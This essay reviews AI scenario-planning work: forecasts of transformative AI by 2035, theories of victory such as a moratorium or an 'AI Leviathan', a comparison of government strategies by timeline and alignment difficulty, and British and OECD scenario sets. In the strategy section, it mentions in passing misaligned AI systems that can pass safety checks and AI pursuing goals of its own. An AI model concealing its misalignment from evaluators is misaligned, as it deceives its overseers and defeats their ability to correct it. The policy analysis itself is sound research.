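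According to Convergence Analysis's *Conference Report*, the organisers gave participants three trajectories for AI capabilities, ranging from modest improvements on 2024 systems to powerful, general AI agents. The participants took these trajectories as given and described the economies that might result. They then modelled the causes and effects involved, and also made forecasts. The report, published in February 2025, has 80 pages of analysis and more than 100 pages of the participants' own writing and results. Convergence Analysis lists the main results as practical methods for forecasting AI's impact and a map of where the experts agreed and disagreed.

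*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a larger study from the Forecasting Research Institute, later used a similar design. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. When asked to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks, experts raised their forecast to about 4%.

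Growth of 4% would be high for the United States but has happened before, and it's far from an industrial revolution. These experts could therefore accept that AI will become extremely capable by 2030 and still deny that it will be transformative by then. A scenario that specifies only capabilities doesn't settle this disagreement.

### Seven routes to TAI by 2035

*Pathways to short TAI timelines*, which Qureshi wrote and Convergence Analysis published in February 2025, contains the programme's most detailed set of scenarios. It covers how TAI could arrive within ten years and concentrates on compute scaling and recursive improvement.

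Compute scaling means making AI more capable by training it with more computing power. To get TAI by 2035 this way, compute has to remain the main driver of progress, and developers have to obtain enough of it for the necessary training run. Past trends give both assumptions some support. Sceptics reply that developers may run out of good data, that language models may need new algorithms, or that some abilities may require a physical or virtual body. Compute could also fall short because chips, electricity, factories or money are limited, or because governments restrict access.

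One of these objections weakened while Qureshi was writing. Sceptics had cited language models' poor results on ARC, a reasoning test, as evidence that the models could not become general enough. OpenAI's o-series models then did much better on it.

Recursive improvement is a feedback loop in which better AI makes further improvements easier. Qureshi calls the loop direct when AI systems do the research themselves. A company might run many copies of an automated researcher, use them to develop a better one, and then run many copies of that. Indirect loops pass through the rest of society. For example, AI products attract investment, which pays for more chips to develop better products.

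Whether a direct loop produces TAI by 2035 depends on how fast and how long it drives progress, when it starts, and how far away TAI is at that point. Sceptics expect each improvement to be harder than the last, as researchers use up the easy ideas and compute runs short. Qureshi thinks this is a good reason to doubt that progress will keep accelerating, but a weaker one to doubt short timelines. A single increase in speed might be enough to reach TAI by 2035, and so might a loop that only kept progress going at its present rate.

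Qureshi then arranges the possibilities as a decision tree. The first question is whether compute scaling will meet a serious bottleneck in the next ten years. If it does, the next question is whether indirect loops will overcome the bottleneck. The tree then considers whether direct recursive improvement begins, and whether it is strong enough to sustain the current rate of progress or to increase it. Five paths through the tree lead to TAI by 2035:

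| Scenario | Serious bottleneck to compute scaling? | Do indirect loops overcome it? | Direct recursive improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight Path | No | Not needed | Does not begin |
| Dual Engine | No | Not needed | Adds to scaling and speeds up progress |
| Rising Tide | Yes | Yes | Possible, but not needed |
| New Spark | Yes | No | Keeps progress at its current rate |
| New Engine | Yes | No | Speeds up progress |

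Two other scenarios rely on neither mechanism. In LLM Hybrid, developers combine language models with symbolic reasoning or new learning methods, and the resulting design needs only small improvements to reach TAI. In Intelligent Network, many narrow systems become transformative when they work together, similar to Drexler's collection of services.

The tree leaves out how far away TAI is, although several scenarios depend on it. New Spark requires AI to be close to transformative already when the direct loop begins. Straight Path also depends on this distance, because scaling could continue smoothly until 2035 and still fall short if TAI needs far more compute than anyone can supply. Each path in the table therefore has a counterpart in which the same things happen but TAI comes later.

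Another difficulty is that New Spark and New Engine require a narrower set of conditions than they first appear to. In both, the indirect loops are too weak to overcome the bottleneck, but Qureshi thinks direct recursive improvement would probably stall without the money and other resources those loops supply. The scenarios are therefore possible only if the loops are strong enough to support automated research but too weak to keep compute scaling going.

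### Whether more routes make short timelines likelier

Convergence Analysis does not single out any of the seven scenarios as especially likely, but Qureshi argues that the number of plausible routes should itself strengthen belief in short timelines. This depends on whether a reader's earlier estimate already took those routes into account.

Suppose a reader has considered only compute scaling and gives it a 20% chance of producing TAI by 2035. The reader then learns about direct recursive improvement and gives it a 10% chance of succeeding if scaling fails. The total rises to 20% + (80% × 10%) = 28%. If a hybrid design has a 5% chance of succeeding if both fail, the total rises to 28% + (72% × 5%), or about 32%. Qureshi's argument holds for this reader because each new route could produce TAI in cases the reader had counted as failures.

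Another reader starts with a 30% chance of TAI by 2035 by any route, perhaps after looking at surveys. This reader might divide the 30% into 10% for Straight Path, 8% for Dual Engine, 3% each for Rising Tide, New Spark and New Engine, and 1.5% each for the other two. The reader could also split Straight Path into one scenario where developers use synthetic data to overcome a data shortage and another where they never face a shortage. That would make eight scenarios, but the total would still be 30%.

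Even for the first reader, the increase will be small if the routes tend to fail together. A shortage of chips or electricity would limit both training runs and the number of automated researchers a company could run. If scaling fails for that reason, recursive improvement is less likely to succeed.

Sceptics can also count the ways TAI could be delayed. Qureshi describes ten possible obstacles to compute scaling and three reasons why recursive improvement might be slow, but these numbers alone don't show that TAI is unlikely by 2035. Vivid lists can also make an outcome seem more likely than it is, as Tetlock's experiments with scenarios showed.

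A reader of Qureshi's summary asked whether seven plausible scenarios add up to a likely one, and wished that the report had included probabilities. Qureshi agreed that they would have helped, but an early attempt at a model had been so sensitive to small changes in its inputs that it did not seem useful. Qureshi added that the report was more valuable as a guide to the debate than as proof of a conclusion about likelihood.

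That is a fair description of what the report does well. Someone who dismisses short timelines because they expect data to run out has to explain why none of the other routes would work, and the report makes that harder. But the claim that readers should raise their estimates is about likelihood, and Convergence founded the programme behind it on doubts about forecasting. The claim includes no number, so nobody can score it later, which makes it harder to correct than the forecasts Katzke had criticised.

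### Telling the branches apart

The tree is more helpful for deciding what to watch. Qureshi writes that if direct recursive improvement begins within a few years, it is hard to argue that TAI won't arrive by 2035. Suppose a planner in 2025 thought recursive improvement had a 40% chance of beginning soon, and that TAI by 2035 was 80% likely if it did and 15% likely if it didn't. The planner's overall probability of TAI by 2035 would be (40% × 80%) + (60% × 15%) = 41%. On learning that recursive improvement had begun, the planner should raise that probability to 80%.

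The planner could also use the tree to interpret a change in the pace of progress. Suppose a leading company's models began to improve twice as fast, mostly because of AI's own contribution to research.

That would count against Straight Path, in which AI never begins to drive its own improvement, and New Spark, in which AI research only keeps progress from slowing. Dual Engine and New Engine, in which AI's contribution speeds up progress, would fit better. Qureshi allows for both a single jump in speed and continuing acceleration, and one doubling would not show which was happening.

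To choose between Dual Engine and New Engine, the planner would need to know whether compute scaling had met a serious bottleneck. This might not be obvious if, for example, the company's training runs had hardly grown and better algorithms accounted for most of the improvement in its models.

Larger training runs would then have mattered less than Dual Engine suggests, but that wouldn't prove there was a bottleneck, because a company that can improve its models cheaply through better algorithms has less reason to pay for a larger run. The closest match also depends on how scaling is defined. Qureshi's report often measures it in "effective" compute, which grows when algorithms become more efficient as well as when developers use more chips. By that measure, scaling would have continued and Dual Engine would be the closest match. If scaling means only more physical compute, the same facts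 would partly support New Engine.

The difference affects policy because governments can measure and restrict physical compute more easily than they can restrict ideas for better algorithms. A safety rule that applied only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute would not cover models that used less but became just as capable through better algorithms.

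## From scenarios to strategies, and what became of the programme

Katzke's February 2024 article, *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, ended with theories of victory, the successful outcomes that a strategy could aim for, because knowing which futures are plausible does not tell a planner what to pursue. Katzke thought they might be more useful than threat models for judging a strategy, since it is easier to plan for one outcome than against many.

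There was little earlier work to draw on. Hobbhahn and colleagues had described six ways in which the arrival of TAI could go well. In one, a serious accident leads to strict regulation, as with nuclear power. In another, the United States and China agree on safety standards and enforce them. In a third, alignment turns out to be easy, which Katzke considered more of a hope than a plan. Katzke proposed that a theory of victory should be plausible, guide action and be sustainable.

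Katzke used "sustainable" to mean that the risk should keep falling. If the risk of catastrophe is *p* every year, the chance of a catastrophe within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A constant risk of 1% a year therefore gives about 63% over one century and more than 99% over five. If the risk instead starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, the yearly risks add up to no more than 10%, and the chance of a catastrophe never exceeds about 9.5%.

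A reader replied that a constant risk would also be acceptable if it were so low that a catastrophe would take many millions of years to occur, on average. Katzke agreed, but doubted the reader's claim that nearly all the difficulty lies in reaching an acceptable level. Katzke suggested that nuclear risk may have been acceptable after the Soviet Union collapsed, provided that it continued to fall, which it did not.

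In June 2024 Convergence Analysis published *AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory*, in which Katzke and Bullock developed the idea. A theory of victory now had two parts, an endgame and a strategy for reaching it. The endgame should provide existential security, a state in which existential risk is negligible, either indefinitely or long enough for humanity to plan its future. It should also leave humanity free to change course, so a safe but permanent dictatorship would not qualify. The strategy should be plausible and actionable.

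Katzke and Bullock wanted an endgame to have an expected time to failure of several hundreds or thousands of years. This standard allows a non-negligible risk of failure within a century. An expected time of 1,000 years means a risk of 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% over a century, which might be tolerable for a short period of planning. With an expected time of 300 years, the risk over a century is 28%. With the million-year waits the reader had in mind, it is at most 0.01%.

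A theory of victory should also be robust, meaning that it works across all plausible scenarios. Katzke and Bullock expected this to usually require conditional plans, such as one strategy if alignment is easy and another if it is hard. Conditional plans make robustness easier to achieve in theory, but someone still has to find out which condition holds in time to act.

### Three theories of victory

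Under a moratorium, governments would agree to stop AI development beyond some threshold and enforce the limit by controlling access to computing power. If the moratorium held, nobody would build the dangerous systems, and humanity could lift it later. The main difficulty is compliance, because each government has a reason to continue in case its rivals do, and because advanced AI, unlike nuclear weapons, would also bring large civilian benefits. One reader added that better algorithms might eventually let people build dangerous systems on laptops, so a permanent moratorium would have to cover personal computers too.

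An "AI Leviathan" is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that prevents anyone else from building TAI. The first developer might create it alone, or several developers might create it by agreement. It would solve the enforcement problem, but if its makers got the design wrong, it might be impossible to correct.

Katzke and Bullock suggest that a Leviathan isn't worth attempting if the first TAI is more likely to have harmful goals than an ordinary moratorium is to succeed. This rule compares the wrong numbers. If the first TAI had a 20% chance of harmful goals and a moratorium had a 10% chance of holding, the rule would reject the Leviathan despite its 80% chance of having safe goals. Planners should instead compare the 20% with the chance that attempting a moratorium ends in catastrophe, which depends on what happens if the moratorium breaks down.

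Under defensive acceleration, a term from the Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin, governments and companies speed up technologies that protect people, such as cybersecurity and pandemic defences, and delay those that help attackers. Profit-seeking companies are unlikely to do this by themselves. It can also be hard to know in advance whether a technology will help attackers or defenders. Katzke and Bullock thought this approach might work better alongside another, such as a moratorium.

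They did not choose among the three. For people who are undecided, they recommended measures that would help several theories at once, such as raising public awareness.

Two of the theories have precedents in the early nuclear age. The physicist Niels Bohr tried and failed to arrange cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union. Bertrand Russell proposed in 1945 that the United States use its temporary nuclear monopoly to force other countries to disarm, by war if necessary. But a reader objected that theories of victory come from studying what has failed in war, and there are no such failures to study in AI.

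The nuclear cases only partly answer this objection. They show how rivalry defeats restraint and how briefly a monopoly can last (four years, in the American case). But an AI model is far easier for a thief to copy than a bomb, and unlike a bomb, it could pursue goals of its own. The objection is a good reason to distrust any particular plan for AI, but a weaker reason to avoid stating a goal and a route to it, since planners can do that without a precedent.

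### Three strategies compared

The programme's fullest test of strategies came in December 2024, when Sammy Martin of Polaris Ventures, Bullock and Katzke compared three of them across different timelines and levels of alignment difficulty. Convergence Analysis describes the work as a follow-up to its theories of victory. The strategies correspond roughly to those theories but concentrate on what governments and companies should do in the next few years:

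- **Cooperative Development** relies on national and international regulation. Trustworthy developers keep a lead over reckless ones and use it to spread defensive AI through society.
- **Strategic Advantage** has the United States, perhaps with allies, take control of its AI companies and race to build aligned TAI first.
- **Global Moratorium** slows or stops the most advanced AI through limits on training compute and controls on chips, until safety research and institutions catch up.

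Martin, Bullock and Katzke date TAI from the point at which AI can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. That is easier to check than the definitions Convergence had used before. They measure alignment difficulty on a scale from 1 to 10. Their verdicts come to roughly this:

| Alignment difficulty | TAI in under 5 years | TAI in 5 to 20 years | TAI in over 20 years |
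|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy (1–3):** current training methods are enough | Strategic Advantage, or Global Moratorium if TAI is due by about 2027 | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| **Moderate (4–7):** methods that are still experimental are enough | Strategic Advantage or Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development with stronger oversight; Strategic Advantage gains ground at levels 5–6 | Cooperative Development |
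| **Hard (8–10):** alignment needs fundamentally new methods or is impossible | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium, most clearly under 10 years | Cooperative Development, in the hope of a breakthrough |

They reached these verdicts by argument, without scores or probabilities. They gave first priority to avoiding extinction and futures dominated by suffering, second to avoiding permanent authoritarian rule, and third to leaving room for moral and political progress. They assumed that all three strategies were feasible and that the planner began with no preference among them, which they admitted was unrealistic. Separately from the table, they judged Cooperative Development the easiest to get adopted and Global Moratorium the hardest.

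Long timelines favour Cooperative Development because regulation and defensive technology have time to mature. Starting a national race decades early would provoke rivals without securing a lead. Short timelines favour a central project, which can act faster, because the temptation to race or break agreements becomes too strong for cooperation to last. If TAI is two or three years away, Martin, Bullock and Katzke see a case for a moratorium even if alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse.

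Harder alignment strengthens the case for Strategic Advantage, but only up to a point. A single state project can devote as much effort to safety research as it likes, whereas regulators have to enforce standards on many companies, and those standards are harder to write when misaligned systems can pass as safe. If alignment is close to impossible, it doesn't matter who wins, because nobody can control the result.

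This is a better test than Katzke's earlier table on agency, which matched each scenario with the strategy that suited it. This table compares all three strategies in every scenario. But it shows only which strategy does best, not by how much, and a planner who is unsure which scenario is the true one needs to know the margin to choose.

Martin, Bullock and Katzke partly make up for this by asking how easily a government could switch strategies later. It can move from Cooperative Development to either of the others. Strategic Advantage is hard to abandon, because an arms race destroys the trust that cooperation requires. Governments could move from a moratorium to cooperation, but AI might advance very suddenly when they lifted the moratorium if chips had kept improving in the meantime. The three therefore suggest Cooperative Development as the default when planners are uncertain.

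Planners will need to switch strategies as time passes, even if they learn nothing new. In December 2024, the strategy in the table for someone who expected alignment to be easy and TAI to arrive in mid-2031, six and a half years later, was cooperation. In December 2026, with the same expected date four and a half years away, it is a race. The five-year boundary isn't exact enough to take that literally, but racing is the hardest strategy to reverse.

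### When a moratorium is worth attempting

A reader objected that Cooperative Development is the right choice only if alignment is almost certainly easy. The reader argued that even a modest chance that alignment is hard should favour a moratorium, because a catastrophe is so much worse than a delay.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the objection is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is hard. The table gives the percentage risk of catastrophe under each policy. The figure for a moratorium that holds is 10%, which combines a 5% risk of catastrophe with five points for the benefits lost through delay.

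| | Alignment easy (80% likely) | Alignment hard (20% likely) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Development | 5 | 80 | 20 |
| Moratorium that holds | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Moratorium that breaks down | 15 | 90 | 30 |

A moratorium that holds is twice as good as cooperation, even though alignment is probably easy. With these losses, the moratorium is the better choice whenever the chance of hard alignment is above about 7%.

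One of the three replied that the original verdicts assume certainty about the scenario, and agreed that a moratorium would probably do better once planners allowed for uncertainty. But a half-successful moratorium could be the worst result, which is why the last row of the example is worse than the first. Such a moratorium would slow the most careful developers, and someone else might then build a dangerous system before those developers had built defences against it.

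If a moratorium has a probability *s* of holding, attempting it has an expected loss of 10*s* + 30(1 − *s*). This is below 20 only if *s* is more than 50%. If the chance of hard alignment rises from 20% to 50%, the moratorium needs only about a 24% chance of holding. The objection is therefore right that a planner shouldn't choose the strategy for the most likely scenario and ignore the rest, but whether a modest chance of hard alignment justifies attempting a moratorium also depends on how likely the moratorium is to hold.

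The reply also pointed out that governments are less likely to adopt a moratorium than the other strategies. A failed campaign for a moratorium would mostly leave existing policy in place, which matters less than the damage in the example, where governments adopt a moratorium and then fail to enforce it. Readers disagreed about how likely that is. One thought limiting large training runs would gain a year or two at most, because researchers would find ways to do more with less compute. Another expected many years to pass between the first superintelligence, built at a cost of billions, and one that could run on a few consumer chips.

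### The argument against a race

Strategic Advantage comes out best in some scenarios with short timelines, but Katzke also co-wrote a paper arguing against racing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions made by advocates of racing. One is that artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational and know this.

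Under those assumptions, China would have reason to attack an American project before it was finished, because a system that could defeat China's nuclear deterrent would threaten the country's survival. A system that powerful would also gravely endanger its makers if they lost control of it, and racing would leave them less time to develop safeguards. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to escape democratic checks.

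Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a race between both sides at 1, and holding back while its rival races at 0. It will hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, so inspections could prevent a race by building that trust. If it valued racing alone at 4, it would race whatever its rival did, which is the prisoner's dilemma. The argument therefore works only if the dangers make victory less attractive than mutual restraint, and a government that was confident of controlling its system might still prefer victory.

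Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. This is doubtful if the project grows out of companies that already train commercial models in very large data centres.

### What Convergence planned and delivered

When Convergence Analysis relaunched in March 2024, it had three programmes: scenario research (later called AI Clarity), governance recommendations, and public awareness. Its review a year later shows that it delivered most of the publications it had promised but fell short of the larger aims of the scenario work.

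| Planned in March 2024 | Delivered by March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Research agendas for scenarios and governance | An agenda for scenarios |
| A review of AI regulation | Published in May 2024, and the group's most-read work of the year |
| A study of a US register of AI chips | Published in April 2024 |
| Two major technical reports during 2024 on TAI within 15 years | Nearest equivalents in February 2025: the Threshold 2030 report and the report on routes to TAI by 2035 |
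| A recommendation of the strategies that best reduce existential risk across all plausible scenarios | The December 2024 comparison, which found no strategy best in every scenario |
| A handbook, a general-audience book and a podcast | *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, *Building a God* and 23 podcast episodes |

Convergence Analysis also reports that wording from its proposal for registers of AI models went into the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. That proposal came from the governance programme and was not based on the scenarios.

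In July 2024 Convergence founded the AI Scenarios Network, a group of more than 30 researchers from different organisations. Convergence then turned towards economics. By March 2025 its largest project was the AGI Social Contract, on how to share income and power if AI takes over much of human work. *Forging A New AGI Social Contract*, published that April, called for reforms to taxation, redistribution, corporate governance and public infrastructure. The project grew out of Threshold 2030, so the scenario work led to a new line of policy research even though it had not produced a preferred strategy.

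Convergence spent about $950,000 in 2024 but raised $800,000. In March 2025 its nine-person team expected to run out of funds in June and needed another $440,000 to continue until the end of the year. It is unclear whether Convergence found the money, or what Katzke has worked on since *The Manhattan Trap*. The economic project has continued under Deric Cheng, Convergence's former head of AI governance. He is now director of research at the Windfall Trust, a non-profit that aims to spread the economic benefits of advanced AI.

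### Later scenario sets

At least one member of the network, a European think tank called the Centre for Future Generations, later published its own scenarios. It met regularly with other researchers through the network and sought informal feedback from Convergence's scenario programme. Its 2025 study, *The future of AI*, presents five scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion.

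The Centre began with 25 parameters and kept the nine most independent of one another. Each was a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, so there were 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The researchers used a form of morphological analysis to discard many of these, then grouped the rest into about ten types before settling on the final five.

The Centre discarded some combinations because they were less useful to policymakers, even if they were plausible. For example, it left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models for free and large-scale misuse does not follow. The Centre is open about this choice, but the omission biases any test of restrictions on such models, because no scenario includes a future in which the restrictions would be unnecessary. The Centre has since moved its advanced AI programme to a new organisation, Arq.

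The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* describes four scenarios, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress. It draws on expert opinion and a trial version of the OECD's indicators of AI capability, and it contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The British government now uses scenarios routinely. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set that officials developed in 2023, before Katzke's article, and published in April 2025. More than 70 experts helped reduce 32 combinations to 13 and then to the five scenarios in the original set. Departments across government have used these scenarios to test policies.

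The new set also has five scenarios. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030, but Open Frontier has wider adoption and more harm. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. Labour markets adapt in Augmented Growth, but job losses are widespread in Transformation Economy. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and misaligned systems pose severe risks as countries and companies race.

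The first set had quickly become outdated. The Government Office for Science notes that the length of software tasks AI could complete about half the time grew from roughly four minutes of work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

The British scenarios leave out any action by the UK government, so that departments can test a policy without assuming it is already in place. They also leave out probabilities, so a department whose policy works in only some of the scenarios has to estimate for itself how likely those are.
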